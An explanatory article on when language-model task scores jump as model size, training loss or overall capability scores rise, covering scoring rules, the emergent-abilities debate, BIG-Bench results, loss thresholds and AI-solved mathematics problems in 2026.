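# Capability thresholds in language models: when task scores jump as overall scores rise

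## What does it mean for a task score to jump when the overall score passes a level?

A language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pre-training, the first stage of making a model, developers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Nobody programs in the ability to add numbers or answer questions about law, so researchers find out what a model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark can contain one task or many. For example, MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, covers 57 subjects. A task score is a model's result on one task or one part of a benchmark, and an overall score is one number that summarises its results on many tasks.

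The two do not always move together. As developers build larger models and train them on more text, overall scores tend to rise fairly steadily. Some task scores instead stay where guessing would put them, through several sizes of model, and then rise quickly. A jump, in this sense, is a rise in a task score that is large compared with the change in the overall measure over the same range, and the threshold is the level at which the rise begins. (AI companies' safety policies use "capability threshold" for something else, a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards.)

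### Chance level, scoring rules and overall scores

Chance level is the score a model would get by guessing. It is 25% on four-option questions and close to zero on sums where the model has to write out the answer. Since a raw 30% is close to chance in the first case and far above it in the second, the research organisation Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice benchmarks so that guessing gives a score of zero. A raw 40% on four-option questions becomes 20%.

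To see how the scoring rules work, suppose a model answers one question by giving options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the right answer is B.

- Accuracy is the share of questions on which the most probable option is the right one. Here that option is A, so the question earns 0.
- Exact match, the usual rule for written answers, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. For 417 + 385, "802" earns 1 and "803" earns 0, the same as a blank.
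- The probability of the right answer is what its name suggests, here 0.3.
- The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. Here it is 0.4² + (1 − 0.3)² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.70. A model that gives each of the four options 0.25 gets 0.75.

If a little more training moved A to 0.34 and B to 0.36, accuracy on this question would go from 0 to 1, while the probability of the right answer would rise by 0.06 and the Brier score would fall to about 0.58. The last two are continuous metrics, meaning they change gradually with the model's probabilities.

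Researchers use "probability of the right answer" in two senses, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary and may put most of it on tokens that are not among the answer options. Evaluators usually discard that part and rescale the rest so that the options sum to one. If the four options have a total probability of 0.2 and B has 0.06, then B's probability is 0.06 before rescaling and 0.3 after.

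Pre-training loss is computed from the same probabilities but doesn't require test questions. For each token of text, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The pre-training loss is the average over all tokens. It falls smoothly and predictably as models and their training data grow, which is much of the reason jumps on single tasks attracted attention.

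An overall score can be as simple as average accuracy. The current Intelligence Index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them, and gives a model a higher score the better it does on the harder ones. It also fits a logistic curve for each benchmark, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, that shows the expected benchmark score at each value of the index.

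### What "emergent ability" means

Most discussion of jumps goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They add that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted such an ability, and that on a graph its score stays near chance up to a critical scale and then climbs well above it. The idea of emergence reached them through the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about how new behaviour appears when a system gets bigger.

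The one-sentence definition includes neither remark, which has caused a lot of confusion. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that the definition, taken literally, covers any ability that develops gradually, much as professional basketball players have skills they lacked at age five. Wei and colleagues plainly did not mean that. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) treated the two remarks as central and named sharpness and unpredictability as the defining properties. Later writers often conflate the versions. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues with a definition in which the abilities "appear suddenly".

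"Emergence" has other senses too. *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) lists four in use among language-model researchers. One is a property that the model has without explicit training for it, and another, nearly the opposite, is a property that it learned from its training data. Complexity scientists use the word differently. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) say a system shows emergence when a new and simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. This definition does not require a sudden change. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) agree in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense.

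### Three claims in one

Three-digit addition is a much-cited example. According to Krakauer and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. Someone who calls this jump emergent may mean that the measured score rose sharply, that the underlying ability appeared abruptly, or that the rise could not have been foreseen. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

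The steep graph is the easiest to establish, but it is harder than it looks. There is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, and two points cannot show whether the score rose suddenly or gradually between them. *Position* raises this objection to the whole literature on sharp rises, arguing that developers release models in a few widely spaced sizes and that intermediate sizes would probably show a smooth transition. Nobody had trained the missing models to check this, but the burden of proof seems to lie with whoever claims that the rise is sharp.

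A steep graph, even with plenty of points, also doesn't show how the ability arose. Exact-match scoring gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so steady progress on single digits can appear as a sudden gain on whole sums. A model's behaviour can also change abruptly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this in small networks that learn a type of arithmetic. They first memorise their training examples and score near chance on new ones for a long time, then improve abruptly, although the internal machinery for the general solution has been forming throughout. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, uses a separate term, "mechanistic emergence", for cases with an identifiable mechanism. It advises researchers to try a continuous score, other prompts and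 questions of matched difficulty before they claim any kind of emergence.

Whether a jump can be foreseen depends on who is predicting it and what evidence they have, not just on how abrupt it is. Water freezes abruptly at a known temperature, while a slow improvement can surprise everyone if nobody was testing for it. Wei and colleagues mostly mean that the jump can't be predicted by extending the trend in a task score from smaller models to larger ones. That method is bound to fail when the smaller models' scores are flat. Other methods might still work, and their own data give some reason to think so. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answers was already improving at sizes where the ordinary scores were still near chance. They add that this did not let them predict the size at which the ordinary scores would rise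 sharply.

### What goes along the bottom of the graph

Whether a rise counts as a jump also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Researchers have mainly used the number of parameters, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), pre-training loss, or an overall score.

Wei and colleagues plotted most of their graphs against training compute and repeated them with parameter count. The curves looked alike because most developers at the time increased both together. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were an exception, since Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about as much compute to train. For a batch of MMLU subjects, Wei and colleagues put the threshold at 5 × 10²³ operations for both models, but at 280 billion parameters for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla (the batches differ slightly). They say that such a threshold is not a fixed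 property of the ability, since better data can lower it.

Compute has a similar weakness. The same budget, split differently between a bigger model and more text, buys a different loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore put loss on the axis and rewrote the definition to match: an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Their version can reproduce the older one. With the amount of training text held fixed, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

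L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If a task takes off once the loss drops below η, then on a graph of model size it takes off at N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). So one threshold in loss becomes a threshold in size, and a different amount of training text would move it. The drawback is that loss depends on the text used and on how the developer cuts it into tokens, so losses from different training collections are not directly comparable.

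An overall score avoids that problem. Anyone who can run a model can compute one, even if the model's maker publishes neither its size nor its loss, and it puts models from different companies on one scale. But its units have no natural meaning, and it is calculated from task scores.

The steepness of a jump is especially sensitive to how the horizontal axis is scaled. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 175 billion parameters, the range of model sizes over which GPT-3 learned to add takes up nine-tenths of the width, and the rise looks like a long ramp. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 175 billion, the same range takes up half the width, so the rise looks steeper. Changing the axis doesn't change which model was the first to score above chance, as long as the models stay in the same order, but it can change whether the rise looks sudden.

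### Ten tasks that jump and an average that does not

An overall score can rise steadily even if the score on every task in it jumps. The table below has ten invented four-option tasks and eleven models, numbered from weakest to strongest. The score on each task stays at 25% up to some model, then jumps to 85% and stays there.

| Task (score in %) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
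| Rhymes | 25 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Capital cities | 25 | 25 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Past tenses | 25 | 25 | 25 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Short sums | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Unit conversion | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Timetables | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
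| Syllogisms | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Tax rules | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Chess puzzles | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 85 | 85 |
| Geometry proofs | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 85 |
| Average | 25 | 31 | 37 | 43 | 49 | 55 | 61 | 67 | 73 | 79 | 85 |

Every task jumps by 60 points, but the average rises by six points at a time. The bottom row would be the same if each of the ten tasks had improved by six points per model, so you can't tell from a smooth average whether the individual tasks jumped or improved gradually.

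Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that pre-training loss behaves like that bottom row. In their model, a network learns skills in discrete chunks, starting with the most frequently useful, and if usefulness falls off as a power law, so does the total loss. They confirmed this on toy datasets but call their evidence for real language models tentative. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, shows the effect of averaging more clearly. AI agents worked on 134 long tasks for at least 12 hours each. Scores on single tasks plateaued, jumped abruptly and sometimes fell, but the average over all tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve (R² = 0.998), and the fit improved steadily as the team averaged over more tasks. The study plots scores against hours of work rather than model size, but averaging works the same way.

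A jump in a task score can itself raise the overall score that is meant to explain it. In the table, the jump in unit conversion accounts for the entire rise in the average from 49 to 55, which makes it appear that the skill has a threshold at about 50. Models 4 and 5 both average 51.7 on the other nine tasks, so the rest of the table does not distinguish the model that can convert units from the one that cannot.

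A jump in one task's score also raises any overall score that includes it, though by less when the overall score covers more tasks. In an index of nine evaluations, such as Artificial Analysis's, a 60-point rise on an evaluation of average weight raises the total by nearly seven points. In a plain average of 41 benchmarks, the same rise would add about one and a half points. The simplest remedy is to recompute the overall score without the task being studied before looking for a threshold.

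## Which tasks have jumped, and by how much?

Researchers found most of the well-known jumps in five families of models from 2020 to 2022: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. All five are long out of date. Each family came in several sizes, so researchers could give every size the same test and see where the scores jumped. LaMDA, for example, had thirteen sizes, from 2 million to 137 billion parameters.

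The standard method was few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before the question and the model continues the pattern without extra training.

### Three-digit sums

The addition results come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. For each type of sum, the researchers generated 2,000 random problems and scored the answers by exact match. Accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from under 10% with 13 billion parameters to 80.2% with 175 billion. Later writers usually put the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 1%.

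How far accuracy had risen depended heavily on the length of the sum. On two-digit additions, the 13-billion-parameter model was right about half the time, and the largest model was right every time. The largest model's accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit additions and about 10% on five-digit ones.

The model seems to have attempted the calculations rather than recalled memorised answers. The researchers searched its training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, and many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1.

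Many other scores didn't jump. OpenAI also tested GPT-3 on five word puzzles, such as anagrams, and the scores mostly rose smoothly with model size. The score for removing stray punctuation from the middle of a word turned upward at the largest model. Every model failed at restoring a word from its reversed letters.

### The 2022 catalogue

Two years later Wei and colleagues collected results like these from many papers. The table gives their main few-shot examples. Each row names the first model in its family to score clearly above chance.

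| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classification | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Relating concepts such as directions to a grid written in text | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
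| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The thresholds span a nearly 200-fold range of compute. A threshold is only where the rise begins, so the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 appears in the second row even though it gets more than nine in ten three-digit additions wrong.

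Results on the Word in Context task show that a flat score is not necessarily a limit. The largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance with one example in the prompt. Its developers suspected that its one-directional design was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design, but its score still jumped between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

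The evidence for a jump is less clear on TruthfulQA. The benchmark was built from questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, which partly explains why GPT-3's scores stay flat as its size increases. Gopher scored at chance at every size except the largest, which scored more than 20 points above chance. But Wei and colleagues list BIG-Bench's version of TruthfulQA among the tasks where models beat chance and their scores are unrelated to size.

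MMLU scores can also be broken down by subject group. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Gopher and Chinchilla scored around chance in all four groups (humanities, social science, STEM and "other"). The largest versions, with 280 billion parameters for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, did better in every group, and improved most in social science and humanities and least in STEM. Plausibly, humanities questions depend on recall, and bigger models can store more facts, while STEM questions more often need several steps of working. The breakdown doesn't test this, though. It also can't show how steep the rises were, because training compute increased 43-fold for Gopher and 66-fold for Chinchilla between the two sizes, with no model in between.

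The catalogue also includes techniques that help only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions, a round of extra training, made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. The threshold was much lower for training a model to write down its working for eight-digit additions, which began to help at 40 million parameters.

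Two of the researchers sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found 67, roughly a third, on which scores stayed near chance and then jumped. The jump appeared with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model on 25 of these tasks and only with a PaLM model on the other 42. Scores improved smoothly on another 58 tasks, and no model beat chance on 45. The remaining 40 were too noisy, got worse with model size, or fit none of these categories. Jumps were therefore common, but most tasks did not show one.

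It is hard to say what the 67 tasks have in common. Going by the labels that BIG-Bench's contributors gave their tasks, jumps were most frequent in analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. A relatively low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks jumped, even though addition is the usual example. Most labels covered fewer than twenty tasks, and Wei and colleagues concluded that there was no clear trend.

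### Putting a number on a jump

Sorting by hand is subjective, since "near chance" has no agreed cut-off. The creators of BIG-Bench had already proposed two formulas, "linearity" and "breakthroughness", in their own 2022 paper. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, restate them. Take the scores y₁, y₂, and so on, in order of model size, and let z be the change from each score to the next. I(y) is the overall improvement: the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest comes after the highest. Then

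L (linearity) = I(y) / √(mean of the z²)

B (breakthroughness) = I(y) / √(median of the z²)

L and B differ only in that L uses the mean of the squares and B uses their median. One huge step raises the mean but barely changes the median, so it lowers L and leaves B high.

Suppose six models score 24, 25, 27, 26, 25 and 65. The improvement is 65 − 24 = 41. The steps are 1, 2, −1, −1 and 40, and their squares are 1, 4, 1, 1 and 1,600. The mean of the squares is 321.4 and its square root is 17.9, so L = 41/17.9 = 2.3. The median of the squares is 1 and its square root is 1, so B = 41/1 = 41. If the scores had instead been 24, 32, 40, 48, 56 and 64, every step would be 8, and L and B would both be 40/8 = 5. With six models, the highest possible L is 5.

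B has no such ceiling, but it is sensitive to small changes in the early scores. If the first five scores had been 24, 28, 24, 28 and 24, B would drop from 41 to about 10, even though the final jump would be slightly bigger. B therefore partly measures how much the scores vary before the jump. If most of the steps are exactly zero, as can easily happen when exact-match scores stay at 0%, the formula divides by zero.

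"Beyond the Imitation Game", the paper that introduced BIG-Bench, reports that tasks that improved steadily tended to rely on knowledge or memorisation, while breakthroughs tended to come on tasks with several steps or components, or with strict scoring rules. Berti and colleagues mention figure-of-speech detection, identifying chemical elements and modified arithmetic as tasks with high breakthroughness.

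### Following 74 tasks through training

Comparing finished models gives only a handful of points per task. Xia and colleagues got many more by testing models partway through training. They used six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with 18 to 36 checkpoints of each. All the models were trained on the same text, cut into tokens in the same way. The researchers tested them on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples before each question.

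The horizontal axis was perplexity on text held back from training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08. At that perplexity, the model is roughly as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Average accuracy over the 74 tasks followed perplexity closely, and models of different sizes scored about the same when their perplexity was the same. At equal training compute, the smaller models scored higher, except for the very smallest.

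The team then picked out twelve tasks that improved steadily with model size and six that jumped. They used L and B for this, but found the formulas insufficient and also checked the curves by eye. The six were:

- matching lines of code to descriptions
- questions about human organs and senses
- judging which phrases are related
- matching Swahili proverbs to English ones
- questions about the Tao
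- working out what an indirect answer implies

As a group, the tasks showed a steep rise in scores once perplexity fell below about 8. In the two largest models, the gap between the perplexities of the right and wrong options began to widen at the same point.

Taken one at a time, though, the six tasks look less dramatic. Scores that rose sharply when Xia and colleagues compared finished models rose gradually, with a lot of fluctuation, when they followed checkpoints saved during training. That fits with the finished models being too far apart to show the scores in between. There could still be a threshold, because a curve can bend upward at a perplexity of 8 without jumping, but much of the sharpness of these jumps seems to come from missing data points. These results all come from one family of models, and the team warns that perplexity may be a poorer guide when models learn from different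 text.

There is another problem with lists of jumping tasks, which is that they don't agree. The next table compares the labels for seven tasks.

| Task | Wei and colleagues (GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM) | Xia and colleagues (OPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase relatedness | jump | jump |
| Swahili–English proverbs | jump | jump |
| Figure-of-speech detection | jump | steady |
| Misconceptions | jump | steady |
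| Strange stories | jump | steady |
| Human organs and senses | steady | jump |
| Indirect answers | steady | jump |

BIG-Bench's formula classes the chemical-elements task as a breakthrough, but Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks that improve smoothly. Some of this disagreement must be noise. Wei and colleagues point out that one of their jumping tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions. On 32 four-option questions, a model that guesses will typically score about eight points above or below 25%. The rest of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between model families, in which case "this task jumps" means only that it jumped in the models tested.

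### Smaller models catch up

Wei and colleagues already had evidence in 2022 that the parameter counts they had catalogued for these jumps could fall. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion both scored near chance, while PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion. PaLM at that size had also used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. The tasks included spotting anachronisms, reading comprehension from a graduate admissions exam, and answering questions in Persian. Nobody had isolated the cause, but the researchers guessed that it was better training data, with more computer code and more languages than LaMDA's, and design changes such as splitting numbers into single digits.

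Techniques that worked in large models soon worked in smaller ones. One study found that instruction fine-tuning needed about 68 billion parameters, but within months another team got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose outputs people preferred to those of much larger models.

Addition has moved furthest. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three small models did well on simple addition without any fine-tuning for arithmetic. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 100% right, Olmo 2 with 7 billion got 99%, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion got 98.5%. The test questions weren't OpenAI's, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but all three models are smaller than the GPT-3 model that got more than nine in ten three-digit additions wrong. Developers now train small models on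 far more text than they did in 2020, so the compute threshold has probably fallen by less than the parameter threshold.

### Open problems in mathematics, 2026

In 2022, mathematical induction, a standard proof method in school and university mathematics, was among the 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which no model beat chance. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It was one of many open problems solved that year.

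*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the field's main index. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. From 1975 to 2025, a problem in the top 300 had about a 1% chance of being solved in any given year. Since May 2026, the annual rate has been between 38% and 95%, depending on how high the problem ranks.

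The rise also extends beyond counterexamples, which some mathematicians had suspected were AI's main strength. Counterexamples make up only a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

This is an enormous jump in output, and it would be strange if ability hadn't jumped too. But a jump over calendar time isn't the same as a threshold in an overall score. If a capability index rose by 2 points in a normal six months and by 20 in these six, the extra proofs might be no more than a 20-point rise would normally bring. Binder's analysis plots output against dates, and one would have to plot it against the index to tell the two apart.

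The date of a solution also doesn't show how much effort went into finding it. Binder estimates that a successful solution took 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations on average, or about $110, across nine problems with usable data. The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations and $2.7 million, roughly 24,000 times the average and twice the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A timeline of solutions therefore can't show whether earlier models failed at such problems because they couldn't solve them or because nobody spent millions of dollars letting them try.

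Scores also depend on the choice of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released on a single day in October. The company had given a model about 4,000 open problems and reported full or partial solutions to 372, or 9%. In an earlier announcement, its success rate had been 45%. The drop is more likely to reflect different conditions than a fivefold decline in the models' mathematical ability. Leech and colleagues note that the October results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute each, too little for the 10,000-agent swarms used in earlier work, and the two sets of problems may not have been equally hard. Releasing the results on a single day also makes months of work look like a sudden jump.

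A proper test would give a series of models with known overall scores the same list of problems and the same budget for each problem. Older models are well suited to this because their training text can't contain solutions found after that text was collected, but newer models will need fresh problems.

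## Is there a level of training loss at which tasks take off?

Pre-training loss puts models of different sizes and training lengths on one scale, since a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less. If a skill depends on how well a model predicts text rather than on its size, both models should acquire it at the same loss.

It wasn't obvious that pre-training loss would predict task scores. A task score depends on the model's loss on the test answers, while pre-training loss is an average over all the training text, very little of which is exam questions. Du and colleagues point out that loss varies from document to document. On questions unlike anything in the training text, other factors such as model size may also affect the score.

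### Thirty-one models, one collection of text

Du and colleagues trained all their models with the same tokeniser, basic design and mixture of text, which had four English tokens to every Chinese one. The three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. The first two were each trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. The team saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve datasets.

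| Kind of task | English | Chinese | Score as loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | rises from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | rises from the start |
| Questions about a passage | RACE | C3 | rises from the start |
| What a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | rises from the start |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | at chance until about 2.2 |
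| Maths word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | at chance until about 2.2 |

On the last four datasets, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9), and then their scores rose. On every dataset, the points for the three model sizes lay on the same curve. When the team plotted scores against compute instead, the three sizes followed different curves on most tasks.

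Checkpoints from the middle of a training run can be misleading, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters as training goes on, and a mid-run checkpoint hasn't been through the final stage. The team therefore trained 28 more models from scratch, each with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, and let each one finish its schedule. Their results fell on largely the same curves, but all 28 models scored close to chance on the four late tasks, so they only support the flat part of those tasks' curves. The claim that models of different sizes take off at the same loss is based on three training runs, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that MMLU scores near the take-off point depend on the random seed.

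Other developers' models could not show whether tasks take off at a particular training loss. When scores were plotted against loss, the points for four sizes of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, mostly fell on shared curves, as did those for Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints. But the largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints. The team also found turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks, but with the same three models it had trained itself.

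### The test with continuous metrics

Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the threshold by rescoring the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. Both metrics improved once the loss fell below the threshold, as accuracy had.

The Brier score had already been falling before that, but the team argues that this wasn't early progress. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that also ignores the question but gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's only because it isn't overconfident. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has any grasp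 of the questions, and the models didn't score that low until they had passed the threshold.

The same argument applies to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's finding that jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect, reasonably, that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each plotted score by the number of options. If so, guessing would earn 0.25 on two-option questions, 0.1875 on four-option questions and 0.16 on five-option questions, and only the largest model did better.

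The test makes it hard to attribute the MMLU and C-Eval thresholds to accuracy scoring. It didn't cover GSM8K or its Chinese version, which were scored by exact match, so the scoring method could still explain the thresholds for half of the late tasks.

It also matters what kind of curve the test confirmed. Past 2.2, scores climbed gradually, so the evidence is better for a threshold than for a jump. The loss-based definition of emergence allows for this. With scores rescaled so that guessing earns zero, it says

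score = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. Nothing in the formula says that f has to rise steeply.

### Are the late tasks simply harder?

Du and colleagues guess that the two groups differ in difficulty. RACE and MMLU both use multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, so format alone doesn't explain why RACE rises early and MMLU late. But RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge of law, history, computer science and other subjects. GSM8K problems take several steps to solve. The guess is plausible, but the team had no separate measure of difficulty, and without one it is easy to call a task hard just because it took off late.

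Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to an independent measure in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They built 91 small tasks, some by chaining others together. For example, one task was to turn "run" into "running", and another was to do that and then put the result in capitals. They followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The order was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.81), and combined tasks usually came after their parts.

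This supports the idea that harder tasks come later, at least where "harder" means "built from other tasks". Liu and colleagues timed the tasks by training tokens, not loss, but loss generally falls during training, so the order should be much the same. Their results suggest many thresholds spread throughout training, which makes a shared threshold at a loss of 2.2 look more like a coincidence. The stable order disappeared, however, when they timed each task by when a model reached some fraction of its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

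The coincidence is also less striking than it first looks, because the four datasets amount to two kinds of task. GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval is the same sort of exam as MMLU. The data also don't show exactly where the take-off happens. A one-point rise above chance stands out clearly from the noise on MMLU's 14,042 questions but not on C-Eval's 1,346, so the same improvement would become visible later on C-Eval.

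Models also don't always learn first what people find easy, and the parts of a single task can take off at different times. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small models to predict several interleaved sequences of numbers, each marked with a label. To resume an interrupted sequence, a model had to use the label to recall which sequence it was, then continue it. The models learned to continue sequences much earlier in training than they learned to use the labels, although using a label seems easier to a person. Checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open language models, showed a similar gap on a translation task.

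### The threshold on other training text

A loss of 2.2 is meaningful only for this corpus and tokeniser. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a page of text, but the first model's tokeniser splits it into 1,300 tokens and the second's into 1,500. If the first model's loss is 2.2 per token, the second's is about 1.9. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on the same public text and correcting for the tokeniser.

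That would fix the units, but probably not the threshold. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints of models that differed in training text, tokeniser, design and size. They related each model's loss on ordinary text to its loss on the right answers to test questions, and found that the two followed a curve of the form

L_task ≈ K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

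where the E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach and K and κ are fitted constants. Model size and training settings barely moved the curve, and the tokeniser and design moved it only a little. Different training text moved it a lot, even though the team measured loss on the same validation text for every model in that comparison. Two models can therefore predict a given text equally well and still differ on the test questions because they learned from different collections. A take-off point in loss would presumably shift as well.

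Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't look for take-off points, and their smooth curves don't rule out such points. One of their models never beat chance on the ARC-Challenge science questions, but its loss on the right answers still followed the curve. A model can assign steadily higher probability to the right answers without getting better at distinguishing them from the wrong ones.

*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) also reports that the relation between training loss and test results differs between training collections. The relation between loss on a task's right answers and the error rate on that task was fairly consistent across collections, though hard to fit with a formula. This suggests that if any loss threshold carries over from one collection to another, it is more likely to be a threshold in the loss on the task itself than in training loss.

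*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance followed a clear linear trend with pre-training loss only 39% of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the current view is that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays fixed. Even then there are exceptions, many involving reasoning.

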